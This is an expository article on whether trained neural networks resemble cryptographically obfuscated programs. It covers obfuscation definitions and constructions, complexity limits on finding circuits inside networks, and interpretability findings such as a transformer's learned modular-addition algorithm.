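# Whether trained network weights resemble obfuscated programs in practice

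## Trained networks, obfuscated programs and why they are compared

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it does the same job but its workings are hard to understand. The workings of a trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image recognition, are also hard to understand, although nobody set out to hide them. Researchers who try to explain networks want to know how close the resemblance is, because if networks resemble the strongest obfuscated programs cryptographers can build, no feasible amount of work will be enough to explain them. If networks are merely large and untidy, researchers may eventually be able to explain them with patience and better tools.

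### What a neural network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might hold the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". In between stand layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). For a whole layer at once the rule is

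h_i = relu(h_{i−1} W_i + b_i), starting from h_0 = x,

where x is the input, W_i the table of weights for layer i and b_i its biases. The numbers h_i are the activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. The weights (also called parameters, and here taken to include the biases) stay the same from one input to the next, so whatever the network "knows" has to be in them. A network of this plain build is a multi-layer perceptron. Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain multi-layer perceptrons along with other parts.

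A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts with random weights and runs the network on examples. It then measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones as a single number, the loss L, and works out for every weight w whether a small increase would raise or lower L. It moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. This method is called gradient descent, and a training run repeats the step a very large number of times.

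Programmers write the training procedure, but nobody writes the steps by which the finished network tells a cat from a dog, and the loss does not usually reward legible weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the process to growing a plant or a bacterial colony, because people set the conditions but the structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. He writes that people who look inside find "vast matrices of billions of numbers".

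### Obfuscated software

Suppose a company wants to stop people from finding and disabling the routine in its product that checks the customer's licence key. Renaming every variable to gibberish helps a little. A virtual-machine obfuscator helps much more. It invents an instruction set for a computer that does not exist, translates the licence check into it, and bundles the translation with a small interpreter that runs it. Someone who takes the product apart sees a loop that fetches a number, looks up what to do, does it, and fetches the next number. The licence check is still there, but it is written in an undocumented instruction set.

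Protections of this sort slow analysts down, but analysts have ways of attacking them. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) points to an arms race in which some analysts treat the invented computer as one more machine to model. The paper treats cryptographic obfuscation as a separate subject. Cryptographic obfuscation aims for secrecy against anyone with feasible computing power, whatever tools they use, and its security rests on mathematical assumptions like those behind encryption. Its best-known form, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that no efficient procedure can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equal-sized programs that compute the same function. This cryptographic kind is the main reason that comparisons between trained networks and obfuscated programs are worrying.

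### Why no method can explain every network

Boolean circuits link trained networks to obfuscated programs. A Boolean circuit is a program written as a fixed wiring of logic gates on bits, and ReLU neurons can imitate the gates. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then relu(x + y − 1) is 1 exactly when both are 1, which is AND. The expression 1 − relu(1 − x − y) gives OR, and 1 − x gives NOT. With enough layers, a network can carry out any Boolean circuit using a few neurons per gate, plus some to carry bits forward. In *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, describes Boolean circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks.

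One can write an obfuscated program as a Boolean circuit and set a network's weights so that the network computes it. A method that could explain every network would explain this one too, and so would undo the obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, as ARC notes in an overview of its research. If someone used it to obfuscate a model's weights, standard analysis of those weights would be hopeless in the worst case.

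The argument is sound given the cryptographic assumptions, but it concerns a network that somebody built so that it could not be explained, and it does not involve gradient descent.

*Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024) considers a network that learns the discrete exponential, the function that takes x to the remainder of g^x on division by a prime p. This function is easy to compute, but recovering x from the remainder is the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers believe is hard even for average inputs when p is well chosen. An efficient method for recovering the input from the network's last layer would solve that problem, so presumably no such method exists.

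In this example, though, only the input stays hidden. The program raises g to the power x and takes the remainder, which is a complete explanation of how it works. A network would be like an obfuscated program if nobody could recover its method of computation from the weights, but being unable to recover data from the activations would not be enough.

### Features, network circuits and the cost of finding them

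Interpretability researchers try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Those in the mechanistic branch hope to identify which parts of a network do what and how they combine, roughly as a reverse engineer does for the licence check.

Researchers first hope to find features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this patch of the image contains a curve" or "this text is in French". Sometimes a single neuron represents a feature, but often a feature corresponds to a direction among the activations, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition, and networks can also compute with features stored this way. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a single layer that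 computes the AND of every pair of input features with far fewer neurons than there are results, then modifies the construction to run a wide range of large Boolean circuits entirely in superposition. It also proves that randomly initialised networks very probably compute all these pairwise ANDs already, which is a reason to take the construction seriously as a guess about real networks. The construction implies that a network could implement a tidy program without any neuron corresponding to any of the program's gates.

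A network circuit is a part of a trained network, including its connections, that carries out an identifiable computation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives the example of an image network in which a curve-detecting neuron in an early layer feeds a later curve detector through a small grid of weights. Researchers read the grid and conclude that the later neuron builds on the earlier one. They assume that no third neuron cancels the effect, which is reasonable as long as no such neuron has been found.

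Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied mathematically how hard it is to find network circuits in multi-layer perceptrons. They defined a network circuit as any subset of the neurons together with the connections among them, and asked two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether a given network has a circuit of at most u neurons that produces the same output as the whole network on a given input. The second is whether it has a circuit within the same size limit that matches the whole network on every possible input.

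Both questions are NP-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Unless P = NP, which almost no theorist expects, no algorithm can answer them correctly for all networks in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size).

One of the proofs starts from the classic hard problem of finding a clique, which is a set of k points in a diagram with a line between every two of them. From any diagram, the proof builds a four-layer network with one neuron for each point, one for each line, and two more. The weights are set so that the network has a sufficient circuit of k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when the diagram has a clique of size k. For k = 4, the circuit has six line neurons, four point neurons and the two extra ones, or 12 in total. A method that could always find a circuit of this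 size could therefore be used to find the clique.

Finding a circuit close to the smallest is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a network circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and that none can guarantee getting as close to the minimum size, in percentage terms, as one likes. The second result leaves open whether a looser guarantee is possible, such as a circuit at most twice the minimum size. Under further standard conjectures, they also rule out fast algorithms that err in only a small number of cases, and algorithms that are right or fast with high probability. These results hold even though the researcher can see every weight and alter any neuron.

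*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to most of the questions interpretability researchers ask about networks in practice.

| What the researcher looks for | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| At most u neurons that reproduce the output on their own | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
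| At most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons whose activations, copied over from a run on another input, bring that input's output with them | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that include a member of every sufficient network circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| A sufficient network circuit with at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it | polynomial time | open |
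| At least k neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another | polynomial time | open |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, and its solutions are quick to check. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete entry belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a mismatch on every input. Finding small sufficient circuits remains hard even when the network is shallow.

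The problem in the fifth row is easy because neurons can be removed one at a time until the output first changes. The network circuit just before that change reproduces the output, and the last neuron removed is indispensable to it. A widely used automated method works similarly, deleting components whose removal has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this is why the method gives interesting results in some cases, and why the network circuits it finds tend to include superfluous parts and fail on inputs outside the test set.

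These theorems are separate from the argument about obfuscation, and people sometimes cite them for more than they prove. They don't depend on cryptography, and they concern the search for small or critical sets of neurons. The network in the clique proof is easy to understand, because every neuron in its two middle layers stands for a vertex or an edge of a graph that can be read off the weights. Only finding its smallest sufficient part is hard, so a circuit-finding query can be hard to answer even when it is clear how the network works.

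### Hard in the worst case and hard in practice

To call a problem NP-hard is to claim that no fast algorithm solves every instance of it. NP-hardness doesn't determine how many instances are hard or whether anyone encounters them in practice. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula built from AND, OR and NOT can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. SAT was the first problem proved NP-complete, but engineers routinely solve enormous instances of it when they check chip designs and software, because the formulas that arise in engineering have structure that a good solver can exploit. Adolfi and colleagues therefore count NP-completeness as mildly good news, since a researcher can translate an NP-complete query about a network into a SAT formula and run an existing solver on it.

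Training shows a similar gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a theorem on classifiers that accept an input only if it lies on the right side of each of many flat boundaries. These classifiers are a simple kind of two-layer network. Under assumptions from lattice cryptography, no efficient procedure can learn them from examples in general, even if it may output a predictor of a different form. Yet people train much larger networks every day. The theorem allows any distribution of data, including distributions that encode a cryptographic puzzle, and photographs and text presumably do not encode one.

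Worst cases do sometimes turn up. A SAT formula that encodes the search for a modern encryption key is nearly always hard to solve, because cryptographers designed the system so that typical keys would be safe. How often hard instances turn up depends on where the instances come from. Trained networks come from gradient descent on real data, and no theorem mentioned so far describes what that process tends to produce.

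Researchers disagree about whether trained networks will be easier to analyse than the worst case. Adolfi and colleagues grant that trained networks might have internal structure that makes general queries easy, but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing search methods often disagree with one another and return circuits that do not behave like the full model. This evidence is about current methods, and a better method might do better on the same networks. ARC is more optimistic. *Competing with sampling* (2025) predicts that ARC's algorithms for analysing networks will do substantially better on trained networks than the worst-case bounds ARC hopes to prove. An earlier ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, considered methods worthwhile if they find explanations in practice, even if they fail in the worst case. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*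 argues more generally that a plausible story of how interpretability could succeed is enough to answer an argument that it must fail. Whether such a story is true of actual networks is still an empirical question.

### Opaque, random-looking, unexplained, obfuscated

Discussions of this question run together four words that stand for different claims.

A network is opaque, in Amodei's sense, if people who look at its weights cannot see what it is doing. Opacity is common and fairly easy to produce. Most commercial software is opaque to a customer who has only the machine code, because the company keeps the readable source code.

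Weights or wiring can look random and still have a short explanation. ARC gives a small example, a Boolean circuit with eight inputs and a seemingly haphazard arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates, which outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, that regularity amounts to 256 bits of surprise, one for each input. But the bottom half of the circuit is a copy of the top half with the ANDs and ORs swapped and the NOTs on the inputs flipped. By a standard rule of logic, the bottom half therefore always outputs the opposite of the top half. A final OR gate joins the two halves, and since one of them is always TRUE, so is the output. Stating this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise unexplained. The explanation is complete even though ARC chose the top half at random.

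A network is unexplained if nobody has yet produced an account of how it works, which depends on what counts as an account. Most interpretability researchers want one that a person can follow. ARC would accept a formal explanation as large and unreadable as the network itself, provided that an algorithm could use it to predict the network's behaviour. By ARC's standard, a network could be fully explained even if no person understood it.

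Here, a network is obfuscated if there is a much shorter true account of how it works, but no feasible method can find that account. Past failures alone cannot establish this, because the claim also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Researchers also use the word more loosely. ARC writes that most trained networks remain "largely obfuscated to humans" despite interpretability researchers' efforts, which by the definitions above means that they are unexplained. In the same post, ARC considers it rather unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything as precise as a cryptographer's obfuscated program.

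## What it would mean for a network to be obfuscated

Cryptographers have two main definitions of an obfuscated program. No obfuscator can satisfy the stronger one, virtual black-box obfuscation, for all programs. The weaker one, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees less than its name suggests. Neither definition involves training, so applying them to neural networks takes some care.

### Programs as black boxes

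Ideally, owning the code of an obfuscated program would be no more useful than being allowed to run it. The program would be like a locked box that takes an input and returns an output. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, made this idea precise as virtual black-box obfuscation. An obfuscator O takes a Boolean circuit C and produces a new one, O(C), which computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. For every efficient algorithm A that tries to learn something from the obfuscated code, there must also be an efficient algorithm S that does about as well without the code:

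|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ ε(|C|)

Here A answers a yes-or-no question about the program. The notation S^C means that S can run C on inputs of its choice but can't look inside it, and 1^|C| gives S the size of C. The function ε is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof relies on the fact that code, unlike a black box, can be given to another program as input. They pick two secret strings u and v at random, each k bits long. Program C returns v on the input u and a string of zeros on every other input. Program D takes a program's code as input, runs it on u, and outputs 1 if the result is v and 0 otherwise.

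Someone who has C and D only as black boxes learns practically nothing. To get anything but zeros from C, they would have to guess u, one string among 2^k, and to get a 1 from D, they would have to write a program that turns u into v. They therefore cannot tell C from a dummy program that always returns zeros. But someone who has the code, however garbled, can feed C to D and get a 1, whereas D returns 0 for the dummy except with probability 2^−k. Barak and colleagues complete the argument by combining C and D into one program with a switch that selects between them.

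The argument needs one more step for Boolean circuits, because D then has a fixed input length and the obfuscated C may be too long to fit. Barak and colleagues use cryptographic functions to build a version of D that allows the same check on a longer C. This gives them a family of programs whose original source code an attacker can quickly reconstruct from any program that computes the same function. With access only to the box, an attacker cannot do noticeably better than chance at guessing even one particular bit of information about the source code. Even an obfuscator with unlimited computing time could not protect these programs.

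Restricting attention to networks does not make the black-box ideal achievable. If factoring large numbers is hard, the impossibility result also holds for constant-depth threshold circuits. These circuits are closely related to shallow neural networks, because a threshold gate compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a cut-off.

However, Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and the theorem does not imply that every program leaks its secrets. A network could fail the black-box standard by leaking one bit and still hide everything a researcher would want to know.

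### Hiding which program it was

Indistinguishability obfuscation drops the comparison with a box and compares two equal-sized programs for the same function, as described earlier. Formally, for every efficient algorithm A and any two such Boolean circuits C₁ and C₂ of size k, it requires

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ ε(k).

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, explain indistinguishability obfuscation with a polynomial. One program computes (x + y)^16 − (x − y)^16. Another computes 32x^15y + 1120x^13y^3 + 8736x^11y^5 and five further terms. The two expressions are equal, so a programmer can hide which one they started from by publishing the expanded version, a canonical form that is the same whatever the starting point. But a polynomial in many variables can be exponentially longer when expanded, and nobody knows how to compute a canonical form efficiently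 for general programs. An indistinguishability obfuscator instead produces what Jain and colleagues call a pseudocanonical form, which differs each time, but no efficient algorithm can tell which program it came from.

This guarantee doesn't cover programs that compute different functions, and if every program for some function reveals a certain fact, the obfuscated version will reveal it too. Still, Barak and colleagues proved that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator O is essentially as good as any other obfuscator. Suppose another obfuscator O′ can hide a secret of a program C. If we pad C with useless gates until it is as long as O′(C), the two programs have the same length and compute the same function, so O must make them indistinguishable. Applying O to O′(C) can't reveal the secret, because anyone with O′(C) could apply O themselves. Applying O to the padded C therefore can't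 reveal it either.

### What the known constructions rest on, and what they cost

Jain and colleagues report that a 2021 contest invited obfuscations built by practical methods without security proofs, and that attackers broke all 97 entries before it ended. The mathematical constructions that followed the first general candidate in 2013 also had a poor record for several years, as researchers proposed new assumptions, broke them and patched them.

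Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave the first construction whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. That version needed four assumptions, one of them about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A later version needs only three:

- Learning parity with noise: it is hard to solve a large system of linear equations modulo a prime when a small random share of them contain errors.
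- A very simple pseudorandom generator exists. It stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, and each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits.
- The decision linear assumption: in certain groups, which cryptographers build from elliptic curves, a particular combination of hidden exponents looks like a random one.

None of these three assumptions concerns lattices, so the lattice-cryptography results that Anthropic published in November 2026 do not affect them. The construction relies on elliptic-curve groups, so a large quantum computer would still break it.

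Obfuscating a program with any such construction takes an extreme amount of time and storage. An answer on Cryptography Stack Exchange quotes figures from 2017 for a program that computes the AND of 32 bits. Obfuscating it took 23.5 minutes and produced 11.6 gigabytes, although running the result took only 77 milliseconds. Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, has been trying to turn newer designs into working code. According to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, from the Zero Knowledge podcast's newsletter, obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and fill 50 gigabytes, even though such a circuit has only sixteen possible inputs and a table of its outputs would fit on one line.

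Even these figures may make the technique look better than it is. In mid-2025 the team's code hid only a key stored inside the program and left out a step needed for full obfuscation. Suegami (2025) added in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* that the security settings might be too optimistic. PSE, the group that runs the project, lists obfuscation at 64 bits or more among its aims for 2026 in its roadmap, *Machina iO*.

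The underlying design has improved a great deal. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace one slow step with matrix multiplication and estimate that this makes the step at least 2^118 times faster. They still describe indistinguishability obfuscation as far from practical, and their scheme rests on lattice assumptions that are newer than the three above.

In theory the increase in size could be modest. Lu, Mazor and colleagues, in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, cite a method that turns a program of length s into one of length 2s plus a term that depends polynomially on the number of inputs. This result describes very long programs and is a poor guide to the overhead at sizes anyone could run today. They also prove that, unless NP problems are easy, an efficient obfuscator that works for all Boolean circuits with several outputs must sometimes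 add on the order of s/log s gates to a circuit of s gates. For a million gates, that is tens of thousands more, give or take a constant factor.

Nobody has used these methods on a network of useful size. If training produces obfuscated networks, it presumably does so in a way that takes far less computation.

### Disguising one gate

A small example shows how a network could be disguised using only ordinary weights, and why that isn't yet obfuscation. The following four neurons do the job of the single AND neuron described earlier, relu(x + y − 1):

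h₁ = relu(4x − 6y + 2)

h₂ = relu(4x + 4y − 4)

h₃ = relu(2x − 3y + 1)

h₄ = relu(0.5x + 0.5y − 0.5)

output = −1.5h₁ + 0.125h₂ + 3h₃ + h₄

On the input (1, 0), for instance, h₁ is 6, h₃ is 3 and the other two are zero, so the output is −9 + 9 = 0. On (1, 1), only h₂ and h₄ are active, at 4 and 0.5, and each contributes 0.5 to an output of 1, though neither calculation is obvious from the weights.

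An analyst can undo the disguise in one pass. For any positive number c, relu(cz) = c · relu(z), so dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and multiplying its outgoing weight by c leaves the network's output unchanged. The analyst can therefore rescale every neuron so that its weight on x is 1. Then h₁ and h₃ both become relu(x − 1.5y + 0.5), with outgoing weights of −6 and +6, so they cancel. Similarly, h₂ and h₄ both become relu(x + y − 1), with outgoing weights of 0.5 each, so they merge into the original neuron. Reordering the neurons would not have prevented this, because the analyst can sort them.

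Other padding takes more work to remove. Consider the sum

relu(x − y) + relu(y − x) − relu(x) − relu(y) + 2 relu(x + y − 1).

The sum of these five neurons is zero whenever x and y are bits, although no neuron is a rescaled copy of another. The neurons cancel only as a group of five, and only on the inputs that actually occur (at x = y = 0.5 the sum is −1). An analyst who suspects this group can confirm that it cancels by trying four inputs. But if the neurons in a group read 40 bits between them, there are about a trillion inputs to try, and the analyst also has to work out which neurons belong together. A disguise would be hard to remove if the cancelling groups were large and overlapped.

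### Obfuscation by many small rewrites

In *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose a method that, roughly, obfuscates a program through a long series of small random changes, each of which leaves the program's function exactly the same. The method needs very little algebra.

They work with reversible Boolean circuits, which have a fixed set of n wires, each carrying one bit. Each gate either flips the bit on one wire or leaves it alone, depending on the bits on two other wires. Applying the same gate twice undoes it. One can convert any Boolean circuit to this form with a modest increase in size. A rewrite replaces a few gates with a random group of other gates that has the same combined effect.

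Simple versions of this idea don't work because most pairs of gates in a random circuit with many wires don't affect each other, so rewriting a few neighbouring gates mostly changes their order. An analyst can undo this reordering by putting the gates in a standard order, much as one would sort neurons. Canetti and colleagues therefore represent the program as a graph that records only which gates interfere with each other, and choose connected groups of gates in it to rewrite.

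The process then has two stages. In the inflationary stage, each rewrite replaces a small group of gates with a somewhat larger one. This adds redundancy, which Canetti and colleagues measure as the complexity gap, or how many more gates the circuit has than the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Inflation alone is easy to reverse, because an analyst can repeatedly replace small groups of gates with smaller equivalents until the original program is more or less recovered.

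The kneading stage is meant to prevent this. It replaces larger groups of gates with different groups of the same size. The program stops growing, but because the groups overlap, the redundancy spreads over larger and larger stretches. The hope is that no small group ends up noticeably longer than necessary, so that finding the redundancy would mean analysing groups too large to search. In Canetti and colleagues' version, inflation takes about n^4 rewrites and kneading about n^5, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a hundred wires, that is on the order of a hundred million rewrites for inflation and ten billion for kneading.

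Nobody has proved that local mixing is secure, and Canetti and colleagues call their analysis "far from rigorous". They designed the mixing process to hide random circuits of limited length. To protect arbitrary programs, they join hidden pieces and mix again around each join. The proof that this second step works depends on a new assumption about what random long circuits with a known function look like. They also note that short chains of rewrites probably can't link every pair of equivalent programs. Such a chain would be a short proof that the two programs are equivalent, and if one always existed, NP would equal coNP, which theorists consider unlikely. Mixing therefore probably can't reach every equivalent program, but it is enough that an efficient observer can't tell.

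Under this proposal, small random drifts in the weights during training might have an effect similar to that of elaborate cryptographic obfuscation.

### Where the cryptographic definition stops fitting

The probabilities in the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation range over the obfuscator's random choices. In *Mutual Empowerment between Circuit Obfuscation and Circuit Minimization*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Volkovich (2023) write the obfuscated program as IO(C; r), where r stands for those choices. Once r is fixed, only one program is left, and the definition no longer applies. For any particular program, there is always a fast algorithm that explains it by printing a stored explanation, though perhaps nobody knows how to write that algorithm.

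Likewise, no single encryption key is secure in itself, and cryptographers talk about the security of a method for choosing keys. So the question "are these weights obfuscated?" is well-formed only when the weights are a typical product of some random process, and whoever tries to explain them has to choose a method before seeing how the random choices came out. Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, but it doesn't start from a readable program, so there is no C₁ and C₂ to compare.

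The definition also allows a perfectly obfuscated program to be easy to read. Barak and colleagues observe that an obfuscator with unlimited time could list all Boolean circuits of the same size as the original in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the same function. Listing them by size instead would give the smallest equivalent circuit. With either method, two programs with the same size and function produce exactly the same output, so no algorithm can tell which was the original, however long it runs. But the smallest-circuit version would turn a hundred tangled gates that compute AND into a single AND gate, which is easy to understand even though it doesn't reveal which circuit it came from.

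If P = NP, an ordinary computer could quickly find the smallest circuit equivalent to a given one. Impagliazzo and colleagues call this procedure an "ultimate" obfuscator, and Lu and colleagues note that it would add no gates. But anyone who received an obfuscated program could run the same procedure and get the smallest version. More generally, a computer could quickly find any short explanation that it could quickly check. Indistinguishability obfuscators would exist but hide nothing of interest, so satisfying the definition is not enough unless the explanations are also hard to find.

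Under the earlier definition, a network is obfuscated if it has a much shorter true account that no feasible method can find. That definition still has to allow for the random choices in training. A training recipe is an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure, with the random choices left open. A recipe is in the obfuscated regime if the networks it typically produces have true accounts much shorter than their weights, and any feasible method chosen before the random choices are made finds such an account rarely or never.

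An account here must explain why the network produces its outputs, but it doesn't have to reproduce every weight. For the disguised AND gate, it is enough to say that h₂ and h₄ together compute AND and that h₁ and h₃ cancel. "Feasible" means achievable with real computers and research budgets, because a method can run in polynomial time and still be far too slow to use. "Much shorter" is vague. A network could also be in the obfuscated regime for some of its behaviours and not for others.

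Neither this definition nor the cryptographic one implies the other. The smallest-circuit obfuscator meets the cryptographic definition but may produce a readable program. A network might also be impossible to explain yet fail the cryptographic definition because some small clue reveals where it came from.

### Unexplained, obfuscated or irreducible

Some networks may have no short account to find. For example, a network could be trained to give the telephone number for each of ten thousand names, where the numbers are random. Its method can be described in a sentence, since it looks up the name and returns the number, but an account that predicts its answers has to include the numbers. The computation is irreducible, meaning that no such account is much shorter than the weights (assuming the network isn't wastefully large for its task). Nothing is hidden, because a researcher could print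 out the whole list.

Irreducible objects are common. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−9) strings that are at least ten bits shorter, so fewer than one n-bit string in 500 has a description that saves ten bits or more. Real networks learn from highly structured data, so they are generally not like random strings. But languages and the world are full of arbitrary facts, and a network that has learned them has to store them.

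An unexplained network might be obfuscated or irreducible, or it might have a short account that somebody will find next year.

A failure to explain a network is consistent with all of these possibilities. It is informative only if the methods would probably have succeeded on a network that could be explained, and researchers seldom know whether they would have. Testing the methods on networks whose workings are already known helps, but those networks are usually small or specially built.

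In some cases, no efficient method can distinguish obfuscated from irreducible computation. Suppose one telephone-book network stores truly random numbers, and another stores numbers from a pseudorandom generator with a short secret seed. Only the second has a short account, namely the generator and the seed. If the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can tell the two lists apart, so a researcher who found no pattern would have learned nothing about which network they were studying. Finding a correct short account is much more informative, because it rules out both obfuscation and irreducibility for the behaviour it covers.

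### What the obfuscated regime predicts

Some observations would still be more likely in one case than in another. The table gives rough expectations for a whole behaviour of a network, such as adding numbers or recalling facts.

| What researchers observe | Explainable but not yet explained | Obfuscated | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate quantities | They find meaningful ones and can change them with the expected effect | They find meaningful ones only near the input and output | They find mainly separate memorised items |
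| Damage to the weights | Effects vary with how the network does the task | Small damage usually ruins the output | The items stored in the damaged part are lost |
| More research effort | The explained share grows, and the explanations stay short | Very little changes unless somebody breaks the disguise | The explained share grows only as fast as the explanation gets longer |

The best evidence comes from intermediate quantities that the network uses. If a network adds numbers by carrying digits, a researcher might find a direction in its activations that represents the carry, change the carry from 0 to 1, and see the answer go up by the right amount. Such a quantity would be hard to find in a well-obfuscated program, though it may well be there. Canetti and colleagues explain that early constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation typically carried out the original program's instructions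 one after another but used algebra to hide them.

Reading a quantity from the activations is weaker evidence than changing it and observing the effect. The activations often contain enough information about the input to work out almost anything, so a powerful enough decoder may be calculating the quantity itself. Readable quantities near the network's input and output are also weak evidence, because even an obfuscated program has to accept ordinary inputs and return usable outputs.

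Changing activations can mislead researchers in two ways. An edit may push the network into a state that no real input produces, so that the output changes for an unrelated reason. An edit to a real intermediate quantity may also have less effect than expected. In the disguised AND gate, h₂ equals 4 when both inputs are 1, but setting it to 4 on the input (0, 0) moves the output only to 0.5, because h₄ holds a second copy of the result. A researcher might wrongly conclude that h₂ doesn't represent AND.

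Tolerance of damage is a weaker test. Programs obfuscated by cryptographic methods generally depend on exact values, and changing a few of them tends to produce nonsense. Experiments on pruning and rounding examine whether a network still works after many of its weights are deleted or rounded. If it does, that is some evidence against obfuscation. But fragility isn't a reliable sign of obfuscation. Ordinary software often crashes when one instruction changes, and deleting h₃ from the disguised AND gate changes its output on (1, 0) from 0 to −9, even though an analyst can read that network in a minute.

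A program can be both obfuscated and robust. For example, a majority vote among three separately obfuscated copies of a program would still give the correct output if any one copy failed. Training with noise might encourage similar redundancy in a network. Measuring average performance after damage can also miss a small obfuscated part that matters only on rare inputs.

Returns to research effort take the longest to measure and are easy to misread. If networks are merely complicated, more researchers with better tools should be able to explain more of them, and part of what one group learns should help the next. If networks are obfuscated, ten times the effort should achieve almost nothing. If their computation is irreducible, returns would fall in between, since researchers could keep adding to their explanations but would never get them much shorter than the weights.

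A long period without progress might only mean that nobody has had the right idea. Attacks on obfuscated programs can look hopeless until someone finds a weakness, and the 97 contest entries were presumably all meant to resist attack. Steady progress can also mislead, because researchers tend to start with the behaviours they expect to be easiest and publish the ones they manage to explain. They could remove much of that bias by choosing behaviours at random before the work begins and reporting failures as well as successes.

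## Algorithms that have been read out of trained networks

The strongest evidence that trained networks are not obfuscated comes from the networks researchers have explained. Most of these are tiny and learned a single mathematical task.

The earliest examples came from a larger network. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, began publishing studies of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. They traced how neurons that respond to short lines feed neurons that respond to curves, and how a neuron that responds to cars draws on detectors for windows and wheels. The weights show this fairly directly, since the car neuron has positive weights from the window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from the wheel detectors in the lower part. These studies showed that parts of the network could be understood, but each covered only some of its thousands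 of neurons. To explain a whole network, researchers turned to much smaller ones.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock, p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition with p = 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon memorised those answers but kept failing on the other questions. After roughly 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking. To answer questions it had never seen, the network must have learned more than a table of memorised answers, and Nanda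 and colleagues worked out from its weights what it had learned.

The method has four steps. Write w for 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency.

1. The network converts the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle, and does the same for b. As a runs from 0 to p − 1, the point goes round the circle k times.
2. It combines the two points using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). This gives the point for the sum a + b.
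3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, the last layer can store them as weights.
4. It adds up the scores cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) for several values of k and picks the answer with the highest total.

The cosine in the last step reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny, because for any single k some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and these have different near misses. For the answer that is one too high, the five cosines are about 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. They add up to about −2, whereas the right answer gets 5. (The network doesn't weight the frequencies quite equally, but this makes little difference to the idea.)

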